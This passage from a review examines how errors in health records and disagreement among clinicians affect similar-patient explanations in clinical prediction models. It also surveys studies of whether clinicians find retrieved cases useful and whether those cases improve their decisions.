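*Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the charts of 27 children on ventilators with the monitors and with what a researcher saw at the bedside. The charted heart rate typically differed from the monitor's by 11.4 beats per minute, and once by 87. Ventilator settings nearly always matched. Charted drug infusions matched the pumps about 31% of the time. The chart entry and the bedside check could be up to 24 hours apart, so some of those mismatches may reflect real changes to the infusion.

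Charted times are also unreliable. In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering* (Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026), observers timed 1,217 events in operating rooms, and 17% of the charted times were off by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% when nurses charted immediately and 38% when they charted more than 20 minutes late. Some entries are deliberately made to look orderly. A nurse in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* describes giving insulin before the doctor has updated the order, and says the times in the record still look perfect.

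A one-minute timestamp error rarely affects a search, but an error that changes the order of events can. Suppose the index patient's record is "heart failure, kidney injury, dialysis", and a stored patient had the same history, but a timestamp error swapped the last two entries. The edit distance between the two records is 2. A patient who never had a kidney injury, with the record "heart failure, dialysis", is at a distance of 1 and ranks higher.

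A mistake in the index patient's record changes the distance to everyone in the case base, while a mistake in a stored record usually moves only that patient up or down the list.

### Wrong diagnoses and unrecorded deaths

Diagnoses can contradict each other within one patient's file. In *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a study of heart failure records, 12% of visit records listed the patient as having no history of high blood pressure although an earlier record listed one. The figure was about 6% for diabetes. Either entry could be wrong, so the share of wrong diagnoses could be higher or lower than these rates.

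Hospitals also miss many deaths that happen elsewhere. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 904,581 patients seen in two Texas health systems to the Social Security Administration's death file. At least one of these three sources listed 19,691 of the patients as dead, but only 209 were listed as dead in all three. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in linking the records, and the Social Security file has omitted many deaths since a policy change in 2011. A specialised database can be much more complete. The cancer database in *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (Carrigan, Whipple and colleagues, 2019) captured 91% of deaths.

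Deaths are missing from records more often for some groups of patients than for others. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record* checked the hospital records of 3,638 patients whose deaths appear in the Massachusetts state registry. The death was missing for 25.6% of those who had a primary care physician and 42.9% of those who didn't.

### What wrong outcomes do to a risk estimate

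Suppose an index patient has 1,000 neighbours with a true risk of 10%, and the records have the wrong outcome for a random 5% of them.

| | Had the event | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as having it | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Recorded as not having it | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The recorded risk is 14%, and 45 of the 140 patients marked as having the event (32%) never had it. Errors inflate the risk because there are many more patients without the event to mislabel. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, give the general formula:

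*recorded risk* = (1 − *τ*₊ − *τ*₋) × *true risk* + *τ*₋

Here *τ*₊ is the share of real events that are missing from the records, and *τ*₋ is the share of patients without the event who are recorded as having it. With both at 0.05, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.14.

A larger *k* doesn't help with this. With 100 neighbours, the recorded share typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points around 14%. With 1,000, it varies by about 1.1 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 16%, which excludes the true risk.

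Nearest-neighbour methods have a reputation for tolerating wrong labels. Gao and colleagues prove that a majority vote among many neighbours resists random label flips that are equally common in both directions, because such flips never move the share of neighbours with the outcome across 50%. This protects yes-or-no predictions, but the flips still change the share, so a clinician who reads it as a risk gets the wrong number.

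They also prove that a single nearest neighbour lacks this resistance. In the example, a majority vote among many neighbours predicts no event and is wrong 10% of the time. Copying the nearest neighbour's outcome is wrong 18% of the time with perfect records and 21% with the flips.

A single case can be even less reliable if the program chooses it for its outcome. The chance that a neighbour's recorded outcome is wrong is 5% if the neighbour is picked at random, but rises to 32% if it is picked because its record shows the event. If a display shows three neighbours picked this way, as Hou and Wang's does when the prediction is death, there is a 69% chance that at least one never had the event. Hospitals seldom misrecord deaths on their own wards, so the problem should be much smaller for Hou and Wang's data than for a display based on diagnosis codes.

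Missing deaths instead lower the estimated risk. If the two Massachusetts rates applied to patients with a true risk of 10%, the recorded risk would be 7.4% for those with a primary care physician and 5.7% for those without. The patients with less regular care would appear to be at lower risk only because the hospital lost track of more of them. One-sided errors can also change the result of a majority vote. At the lower of the two rates, a true risk of 60% appears as 45%, so the vote wrongly predicts survival.

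If the error rates are known, a program can invert the formula to recover the 10%. Gao and colleagues estimate the rates from the mislabelled data. But their formula assumes the same rates for everyone, which the Massachusetts figures contradict. Correcting the average also doesn't show which patients on the screen have the wrong outcome recorded.

Wrong outcomes can also change who the neighbours are if the system learned its distance measure from outcomes, as several systems do.

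### Labels on which experts disagree

In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023), 30 specialists sorted ten-second EEG segments into six categories, such as seizure. On average, two specialists agreed on 52% of segments, and a specialist agreed with the group's majority on 65%. Jing and colleagues attribute most of the variation to different thresholds rather than different expertise. One specialist may need more evidence than another before calling the same pattern a seizure.

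If one specialist labelled each stored recording, the share of neighbours marked "seizure" would depend partly on which specialists read them. ProtoEEG-kNN avoids this by storing the share of specialists who saw a discharge. If specialists disagree mostly because their thresholds differ, a label of 4/8 probably means a borderline pattern, which is worth telling a neurologist.

Disagreement between clinicians also carries over into models trained on their labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow grade the same 60 patient snapshots from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). They trained one model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 on patients from another database. The models' average pairwise agreement was 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect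 agreement.

Models trained on the consultants' majority vote were consistently worse than the best available model. Sylolypavan and colleagues got better results in most cases by first dropping consultants whose grades a model could not reproduce. This risks dropping good consultants. A consultant who is hard to imitate might be inconsistent, or might be combining the snapshots' six variables in a way too subtle for a model to learn from 60 examples.

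### Experiments with deliberate errors

*CogCBR* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of wrong labels in a case base. The system screens for Parkinson's disease from the way people walk, using recordings from pressure-sensing insoles worn by 66 patients and 49 healthy people. It turns each recording into 18 features, such as walking speed and stride regularity, and finds the seven stored people with the most similar features.

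Liu and colleagues simulated a clinic that starts with 34 stored cases and sees new people one at a time. They compared several rules for adding a new person to the case base. The table gives the results when follow-up confirms every confident prediction.

| Rule | Wrong labels added | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Add only verified labels | 0 | 0.838 |
| Same process, but trust confident predictions | 9.7 | 0.774 |
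| Add only confident predictions, with predicted labels | 11.0 | 0.719 |
| Never add anyone | 0 | 0.750 |

One system performed worse when it added cases labelled with its own predictions to its case base than when it added no cases. The wrong labels were the system's own mistakes, so they tended to fall on people whose outcomes it already predicted poorly. They probably did more harm than the same number of random errors would have.

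*Self-supervised representation learning from 12-lead ECG data* (2021) tested the effect of noise in the data rather than the labels by adding typical kinds of interference to ECGs. One form of pretraining made a model considerably more resistant to noise, while another form made a different model less resistant. Two embeddings that work equally well on clean signals might therefore retrieve different patients when an electrode is loose.

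Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Data Vending on Blockchain*, added random noise to embeddings of patients' diagnosis histories to protect privacy, then tried to reconstruct the diagnoses. As the noise rose from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4, the share of real diagnoses they recovered fell only from 95% to 88%, but the share of reconstructed diagnoses that were real fell from 84% to 51%. The noise therefore mostly added diagnoses the patients never had.

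None of these experiments measures how many neighbours or prototypes change when a record contains an error, which a clinician looking at retrieved patients would want to know. Label experiments also tend to use errors that are easy to simulate. For example, *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) flips training labels at random, with every wrong class equally likely. Real errors differ between groups of patients, and *Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024) argues that their rate can also change over time within a series.

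### Catching errors before the search

The simplest defence is to reject impossible values, but few errors produce them. In *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, 99.9% of body mass index values passed a check that allowed anything between 12 and 70. A value of 25 mistyped as 52 would pass this check. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* used an algorithm to remove implausible heights and weights, but a chart review afterwards found that about 5% of the weights were still wrong.

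Comparing a value with the patient's own history works better. *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations* found this for the heights and weights of American veterans. Adult height is an easy case, though, because it hardly changes. A creatinine level that doubles in two days might be a typing error or a sign of sudden kidney injury, and a program that deletes sudden changes would delete the reading in both cases.

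Robust distances limit the damage from uncaught errors. Suppose one stored patient matches the index patient exactly on 19 features but has a typing error of 10 standard deviations on the twentieth. Another differs by 0.9 standard deviations on each of the 20. The Euclidean distances are 10 and 4.0, so the search picks the second patient. The L1 distances are 10 and 18, so it picks the first. Capping the difference on any one feature would help further. But no distance measure can detect a wrong value that looks normal, like the creatinine of 1.9.

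Neighbours can also help to clean the case base. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) describes filtering out training examples whose labels conflict with those of their neighbours, and proposes correcting such labels instead. Either approach makes sense for images of cats and dogs but is dangerous for risk prediction. Among the 1,000 neighbours with a true risk of 10%, every patient with the event is in the minority. A majority rule would erase the 95 real events as well as the 45 false ones.

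*CogCBR* scores each stored case by how often predictions were right when that case was among the neighbours, and sends cases that score below 0.3 to a specialist for review. This flagged nine of the 115 people, including any the search had never retrieved.

### Disagreement among neighbours as a warning

*CogCBR* also uses the neighbours to decide when a specialist should take over. It first computes a probability *p* of Parkinson's disease from the neighbours' labels, with closer neighbours counting for more. It then computes

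*confidence* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Confidence is one minus the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the neighbours are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. At *p* = 0.7 it is 0.12, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.53. If confidence is below a chosen threshold, the program refers the person to a specialist.

| Threshold | People the program decides | Accuracy |
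|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 87.3% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 92.5% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the program refers 36 people and catches 13 of its 23 mistakes. Liu and colleagues caution that the perfect score in the last row covers only the 16 easiest people, and that a clinic would have to set the threshold using its own data.

They also report that an average of 75% of the neighbours had the same label as the person when the prediction was right, compared with 34% when it was wrong. A clinician couldn't use this difference as a warning sign, because nobody knows the person's true label at the time of the prediction. The clinician could see only the share of neighbours that agreed with the prediction, which averaged 75% when it was right and about 66% when it was wrong.

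Agreement among neighbours is particularly unreliable when the index patient's own record is wrong. Subject 109 was healthy, but six of the seven neighbours had Parkinson's disease, and the program gave a probability of 0.90. The recording showed a normal walking speed, a very irregular stride and no time with both feet on the ground, which suggests a sensor fault. The fault placed this person among patients who mostly had the same diagnosis. Only the threshold of 0.6 would have caught the mistake, and at that setting the program refers 99 of the 115 people.

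Missing outcomes can raise the confidence score. With a true risk of death of 10%, complete records give a score of 0.53. If the records miss a quarter of the deaths, the neighbours appear to agree more and the score rises to about 0.62.

### Can a clinician spot the mistake?

Subject 109 is also the best argument for showing clinicians the evidence behind a prediction. Anyone walking has both feet on the ground for part of each step, so a clinician who saw a value of zero would know the recording was wrong. A probability of 0.90 alone would not reveal the error. For each neighbour, *CogCBR* lists the three features with the largest weighted differences from the index patient, and a faulty value could well be among them.

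Timelines can expose some wrong outcomes too. In the Texas study, 449 of the 5,295 patients whom the Social Security file listed as dead had a hospital or clinic visit more than a year after the supposed death. A doctor who opened one of those records might notice the error. An unrecorded death is much harder to see, because the timeline stops. A display could help by showing the date of the patient's last visit instead of the word "survived".

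None of the noise experiments described here tested whether clinicians notice such mistakes. Liu and colleagues leave a study with clinicians to future work and cite subject 109 as an example of a persuasive but wrong explanation. A direct test would be to plant known errors in patients' records and compare how many clinicians catch when they see similar patients and when they see only a risk score.

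## Do the retrieved patients meet clinicians' needs?

A clinician can catch a mistake in a retrieved case only if she reads it. She may not have time to, or she may want a different kind of explanation.

### What clinicians say they want

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a Toronto children's hospital for *What Clinicians Want* (2019), six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked each doctor to imagine receiving a warning from a model. In the intensive-care version, the model predicted that a patient would have a cardiac arrest within minutes, which the doctor hadn't suspected. In the emergency version, it ranked a patient who looked well as high risk.

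The doctors mainly saw an explanation as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had driven a prediction, how certain it was and, in intensive care, what change in the patient's condition had led to it. They didn't expect the model to be right every time, but they wanted to know when it was likely to fail.

They were less enthusiastic about similar patients. They thought past cases could help with some tasks, such as finding a diagnosis, but did not find them appealing in settings as rushed as their own. They also pointed out that patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, and that similar histories can end differently. Some were curious about past cases because they wanted to see what staff had done for those patients and how it had turned out. Hou and Wang's display doesn't meet this need, because it shows the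 admission notes and the final outcome but not the treatment in between.

Tonekaboni and colleagues derived three criteria from the interviews. An explanation should suit the task without repeating what the clinician already knows. It should help her decide what to do next. It should also be consistent, changing visibly when the prediction changes but not because of design choices that have no clinical meaning.

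Similar-patient explanations can fail either part of the consistency test. ProtoPatient shows the same prototypical pneumonia patient whether the pneumonia score is fairly high or very high. Removing the channel weights and readable features from ProtoEEG-kNN changes which recordings it retrieves but barely affects its accuracy.

Ten interviews at one hospital are weak evidence for general claims, and most of these doctors already knew something about machine learning. They were also thinking about emergencies, whereas a doctor planning years of diabetes care with a patient, as in the Singapore consultation, might be happy to spend several minutes on past cases.

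### What researchers usually measure

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 studies in which people, mostly health professionals, tried out explanations of a working model. The explanations scored features in 58 studies. Only 14 studies used examples, and three of those used examples alone. At least seven of the 14 dealt with medical images and at most three with data recorded over time, so there is very little evidence on clinical sequence predictors.

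The table shows how many of the 82 studies measured each property.

| Property | Studies |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| How well users did the task | 23 |
| Mental effort | 20 |
| Speed | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Willingness to leave a decision to the system | 2 |

Researchers most often measured understanding by asking users whether they understood, and only a few tested it. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also separate understanding an explanation from understanding the model. For example, a nurse can see that three earlier patients had a cardiac arrest and died, and still not understand how the model reached its prediction.

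The studies had 34.5 users on average, but 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions. Most teams also wrote their own questionnaires and almost never reused another team's questions, so levels of trust are hard to compare across studies.

### A survey of 32 clinicians

Hou and Wang compared similar patients directly with other explanations. They recruited 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses or nurse practitioners and three doctors, through Upwork, a website for freelance work. Each participant saw one example of each of four types of explanation, in random order: LIME's word highlights, attention highlights (the 30% of words the model had internally weighted most), three similar patients with matching terms in colour, and GPT-4's written reasons. Participants rated how understandable, reasonable and useful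 each one was, then ranked the four.

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and nobody put the attention highlights first, so at most five put similar patients first. Similar patients were the least preferred for use in real clinical settings, where Hou and Wang report an average ranking of 4. A mean of 4 out of 4 is possible only if every participant ranked them last. If some participants did prefer them, the figure is probably a median or the most common rank, and it makes the participants look more unanimous than they were.

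The results for trust were quite different. Of the three goals Hou and Wang asked about, increasing trust was the hardest for any explanation to meet. But many more participants said that similar patients and written reasons increased their trust than said the same about either kind of word highlight. Participants also found similar patients somewhat easier to understand than LIME.

The participants' comments help explain why people might trust an explanation but not want to use it. Seven found the past cases helpful for clinical work such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis, and nine liked having the overlap highlighted in colour. One was pleased that the program had found patients of similar age with similar ECG abnormalities. However, 14 thought the explanations could be better. For example, the program had highlighted drugs irrelevant to the outcome, and some participants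 wanted closer matches, especially on the chief complaint (the main reason a patient comes to hospital).

The wording of the notes also caused trouble. One participant wanted fewer abbreviations because they could be confusing. The participant who asked for more consistent language pointed to "s/p cardiac arrest" in one note and "s/p PEA arrest" in another. "S/p" (status post) means "after", and PEA (pulseless electrical activity) is a form of cardiac arrest, so both patients had survived an arrest. The search compares embeddings, which may capture the relation between the two phrases, but the colouring is based on matching terms and could easily mark them as different.

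Reading time is another likely reason. LIME highlights text in a note the clinician has to read anyway, while similar-patient explanations add three more notes to read. One participant said that highlighting saves time "and we need that", and that written reasons would be better for in-depth reasoning if there were more time. The Toronto doctors said something similar. Yet when Hou and Wang asked about the amount of information, including the number of similar patients, participants tended to want more, so length may not have been the main objection.

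The survey can't settle this, because Hou and Wang asked each person only how much time their preferred explanation would save. Two thirds of those who preferred written reasons, and three quarters of those who preferred LIME, expected to save considerable or significant time. Hou and Wang report no such figures for similar patients.

The design has other limits. Each participant saw only one example of each kind, so a rating reflects the particular example as well as the method. Hou and Wang had also checked that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant, a safeguard that clinicians wouldn't have on a ward. Most participants were nurses, and doctors who choose treatments might make more use of past cases. The low ranking may also partly reflect this particular search, which Hou and Wang found hard to train, and a program that found closer matches might do better.

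Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians strongly prefer explanations that replicate clinical reasoning, such as similar patients and written reasons. Their ranking supports this for written reasons but not for similar patients.

### Asking clinicians to rate the matches

Researchers can also assess whether the retrieved patients are relevant, separately from the prediction. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, which presents a system that retrieves 50 earlier back-surgery patients, describes evaluating such models as challenging. One difficulty is that nobody can read a whole case base to determine which patients the program should have returned.

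Zelina and colleagues dealt with this by giving their clinicians a short list of five candidates for each cancer patient. An early version of the search picked the candidates: two it rated as similar, one neutral and two dissimilar. This guaranteed that the clinicians saw at least some plausible matches. Each clinician was asked for 500 scores and could enter −1 if two patients were not comparable. The scores can show how well a method orders those five patients, but not whether it missed a much better match among the more than 4,000 others.

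*Evaluation of data processing pipelines on real-world electronic health records data* describes a test with 125 randomly chosen patients. For each patient, two consultants in respiratory medicine ranked the best matches from several methods, without knowing which method had produced each match. They read short summaries instead of full records. The researchers limited the exercise to an hour to avoid fatigue, which allows about 29 seconds per patient. That is long enough to notice that two people have the same disease and are about the same age, but probably too short to compare how their illnesses developed.

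Ratings are useful only if the raters agree to some extent. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. When kappa is low, a search that satisfies one clinician will often not satisfy another.

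### Comparing matches with a clinical score

A cheaper method is to check whether matched patients have similar scores on an established questionnaire. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, did this for SupportPrim PT, a system that helps Norwegian physiotherapists choose treatments for muscle and joint pain. It compares patients on 29 attributes, such as mental distress, sleep and the number of painful sites:

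similarity = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is how important the researchers considered attribute *i*, and *s*ᵢ is how similar two patients are on that attribute, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (the same). Where possible, they based *s*ᵢ on the smallest difference that matters to a patient. For example, pain ratings within two points of each other count as identical. In a simplified example with five attributes, an earlier patient matches fully on four and scores 0.8 on mental distress. Mental distress has a weight of 8 out of a total of 22, so the overall similarity is 0.93.

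For each of 105 patients, Granviken and colleagues found the most similar other patient and compared the pair's scores on two questionnaires. The short Örebro questionnaire assesses the risk of long-term disability, and the MSK-HQ measures current musculoskeletal health. They then repeated the test with a larger case base. The table shows the average difference in scores between a patient and the closest match.

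| Questionnaire | 105 patients | 486 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Örebro (0–100) | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| MSK-HQ (0–56) | 5.6 | 5.4 |

For comparison, judging by the spread of scores among the 105 patients, two people picked at random would differ by about 17.6 points on the Örebro questionnaire and 9.6 on the MSK-HQ, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The search therefore removes a little under half of that difference. A case base more than four times as large improves this only slightly.

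The test is also partly circular because, as Granviken and colleagues acknowledge, some of the 29 attributes overlap with questions in the two questionnaires, so patients who match on the attributes will tend to have similar scores. Patients with equal total scores can also have different problems, since one may score badly because of pain and another because of poor sleep. No clinician checked whether the matches made sense.

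Physiotherapists also may not see the patients whose similarity the researchers tested, because the program shows only past patients whose treatment succeeded. If treatment failed for all five of the closest patients, the program moves on to the sixth, who may be considerably less similar than these averages suggest.

### Asking whether a pair is convincing

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) framed the question in terms closer to what a clinician would see. They studied two models that diagnose an ECG by comparing it with prototypes, which are one-second stretches of real patients' ECGs. One model learned its prototypes from ECGs labeled with diagnoses. The other, ProtoSSL, first learned recurring patterns from ECGs without using diagnoses, then assigned those patterns to diagnoses.

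Seven final-year medical students judged both models on 20 ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses, without knowing which model was which. They said whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the new ECG. The table gives the share of "yes" answers and each model's AUROC on the dataset the ECGs came from.

| | ProtoSSL | Trained on diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
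| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Convincing match | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| AUROC | 0.881 | 0.900 |

The students favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. The *p*-value for each difference was 0.0156, the lowest the test can give with seven people, so all seven must have leaned towards it. They agreed much less about individual ECGs, where Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters, was 0.29.

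A prototype can be a good example of a diagnosis without being a good match for a new patient's ECG. For one heart attack, all seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype as a good example of the diagnosis, and five accepted the other model's. But all seven found the other model's prototype a convincing match for the new ECG, and six found ProtoSSL's convincing.

Song and colleagues used only ECGs that both models had diagnosed correctly, and excluded those with other, potentially confusing findings. This was a sensible way to study the explanations separately from accuracy. However, clinicians most need to judge a match when the diagnosis may be wrong, and the study doesn't show whether the students would have found the pairs less convincing in those cases. Experienced cardiologists might also prefer different prototypes, because students may favour clear textbook examples.

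### When prediction and resemblance disagree

The model the students liked less had the higher AUROC. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses favours patterns that help tell diagnoses apart, even if people don't see them as typical. The comparison is inexact because the AUROC is an average over 71 labels, while the students saw only four diagnoses. It also doesn't prove that designers must choose between a high AUROC and convincing prototypes. After further training on the diagnoses, ProtoSSL reached an AUROC of 0.911, higher than either model in the table. The students didn't rate that version, so it is unknown whether its prototypes were still as convincing.

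The patients most useful for prediction may not be the ones a clinician would consider most similar. A search trained on outcomes can match patients who have similar risks but different diseases. A search that matches on age, sex and chief complaint will return patients who look right to a doctor, but their outcomes will be a poor guide to the index patient's risk if that risk depends mostly on, say, kidney function. TRACER's three displayed cases show this second problem. The patients were all in their eighties with the same two conditions, and a clinician might well rate them as very similar to one another, but two died and one survived.

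Similarity ratings therefore can't replace a check on outcomes, and an accurate forecast doesn't show that the cases are worth reading. Which test matters more depends on what the clinician wants. If she wants to know the risk, the neighbours' outcomes have to predict outcomes for new patients, and it matters less whether the neighbours look like her patient. If she wants ideas for treatment, as some of the Toronto doctors did, the cases need to share her patient's disease and treatment options. A general question such as "How similar are these patients?" leaves raters to guess which kind of similarity the researcher means. Zelina and colleagues avoided much of this by asking about treatment, medication and other categories separately.

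### How much stated trust and preference can show

Trust is useful if it rises when a prediction is right and falls when it is wrong. Hou and Wang asked whether each explanation increased trust, not whether the increase depended on the prediction being right. Their search returns only cases that support the prediction, so it could also increase trust in a wrong one.

Their model also gave clinicians limited reason to trust it. It classified about 88% of patients correctly, while predicting survival for everyone in the test data would have been right about 90% of the time. The model still has some use because, unlike that simple rule, it identifies some of the patients who die. But participants who trusted it more after reading three similar cases had not necessarily learned anything about how often it is wrong.

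Clinicians' stated preferences are better evidence of what they will use than of how good an explanation is. If they say they wouldn't want similar-patient explanations on a ward, designers should take that seriously, because retrieved cases can't help if nobody reads them. But people may like written reasons simply because they are short and fluent, so their popularity doesn't show that they are accurate. Hou and Wang suggest combining written reasons with retrieved cases as evidence, which seems promising if each reason points to a specific passage that the reader can check.

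### Needs that studies rarely measure

The Toronto doctors' main objection was about time, but few researchers have measured it. Of the 82 studies in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 12 considered speed and only eight of those timed their users. At one minute per note, reading three notes for each of 20 patients would take an hour. A summary such as "four of the ten closest patients had complications" takes seconds to read, so a fair comparison would time the summary and the full cases separately. It would also record how often clinicians open the cases without being asked.

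Fit with the workflow has received even less attention. Only one of the 82 studies specifically asked users how the explanations would fit into their work. The fit probably varies within a single hospital. Hou and Wang's participants wanted speed in intensive care and surgery, and more detail for planning treatment afterwards. Past cases may suit a weekly case conference much better than a cardiac arrest alarm, although none of these studies compared the two.

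The Toronto doctors also wanted help justifying their decisions to patients and colleagues. Researchers could test whether the retrieved cases help by having a doctor explain a decision to a colleague, with and without the cases, and asking the colleague whether the explanation was adequate. Ratings of trust or similarity don't measure whether the cases help doctors justify their decisions.

The doctors told Tonekaboni and colleagues that they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Most of the studies in the 2025 review tested a prototype on a single occasion, so they can't show whether a clinician who found similar patients reassuring on the first day would still open their records three months later.

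## Do similar-patient explanations improve clinical decisions?

Clinicians usually see similar patients alongside a prediction. If their decisions then improve, the improvement may come entirely from the prediction, because clinicians can do better just by copying an accurate model. Studies have found clear gains from predictions, but they haven't shown that similar cases add much. A Norwegian trial of a case-based system in routine care found no benefit for patients.

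### Reading brain recordings with and without help

Intensive-care staff use EEG to watch for seizures and for seizure-like patterns that can also harm the brain, but specialists aren't always available to read the recordings. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, present a system called ProtoPMed-EEG that sorts recordings into six categories: seizure, four seizure-like patterns, and everything else. They trained and tested it on 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Each recording lasts 50 seconds, and the model processes it as follows:

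1. A neural network turns each ten-second stretch into 255 numbers, then joins the five lists into one list of 1,275.
2. The model compares this list with 45 prototypes by the angle between them. Each prototype is a real recording with at least 20 expert votes on its category. Thirty prototypes represent one category each, and 15 represent patterns that fall between two categories.
3. It multiplies each similarity by an "affinity", a learned number for how strongly that prototype counts for or against a category, and adds up the results.
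4. It converts the six totals into probabilities.

Apart from a constant factor, the score for category *c* is

*score*_c = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ_c cos(*z*, *p*ⱼ)

where *z* is the new recording's list, *p*ⱼ is a prototype and *a*ⱼ_c is its affinity for the category. In one published example, the three closest prototypes have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760, and they add 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417 to the score. The least similar of the three therefore contributes the most, which a reader would not guess from looking at the recordings.

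Eight clinicians completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialities. None was an EEG expert. Each sorted the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. Barnett and colleagues randomly assigned which clinicians had help first. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. The clinicians recognised 45% of the seizures without help and 65% with it. They also took longer with help, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

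Practice explains little of this gain. The preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists each person's results. All eight did better with the system's help, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The five who had help in the second session gained an average of 27 points, and the three who had help in the first session gained an average of 20. If practice adds the same amount for everyone, practice accounts for about 3.5 points and the system for about 23.5.

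However, the study design does not separate the effect of the prototype from that of the prediction. The screen showed one prototype, a sentence naming its category, and a bar chart of the model's probabilities. A clinician could pick the tallest bar without looking at the prototype, and no participant saw the bar chart alone. In comments afterwards, one user called the probabilities useful, while another wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg."

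The test was also easier than work on a hospital ward would be, because Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the experts largely agreed. Two specialists generally agree on only about half of all recordings of this type. The paper reports accuracy over all 100 recordings, so the results don't show what the clinicians did when the model was wrong.

### What prototypes add to a prediction

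*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. There were three stages, at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. The participants worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with prototypes in the third. The prototypes were parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one.

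| What the clinicians saw | Average error (days) |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 |
| Image, prediction and prototypes | 14.3 |

The prediction cut the error by almost eight days. The prototypes cut it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% interval for their effect, calculated from the published changes for each participant, runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days.

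Results also varied widely between people. Six participants did better with prototypes, two of them by 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, such as their experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. One participant could not understand why some explanations came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Another lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions.

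All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the last improvement. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally estimate age from measurements, not by eye. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by accepting its estimate.

### Summaries of neighbours in sepsis

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give, when to start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how information from similar patients affects these choices. They asked 25 critical-care fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud while deciding on treatment for four real patients from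 the Boston records (MIMIC-IV). Each doctor saw a different AI display for each of three patients and no display for the fourth.

All the displays used one model, which learned embeddings by reconstructing patient records that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. For each of the four patients, the program found the 100 nearest neighbours and summarised them. Depending on the display, a doctor might see how many neighbours had died, how many had received a given treatment, or which of the patient's features were typical or unusual for the group. The doctors never saw an individual neighbour's record, so the study doesn't test whether reading similar patients' records helps.

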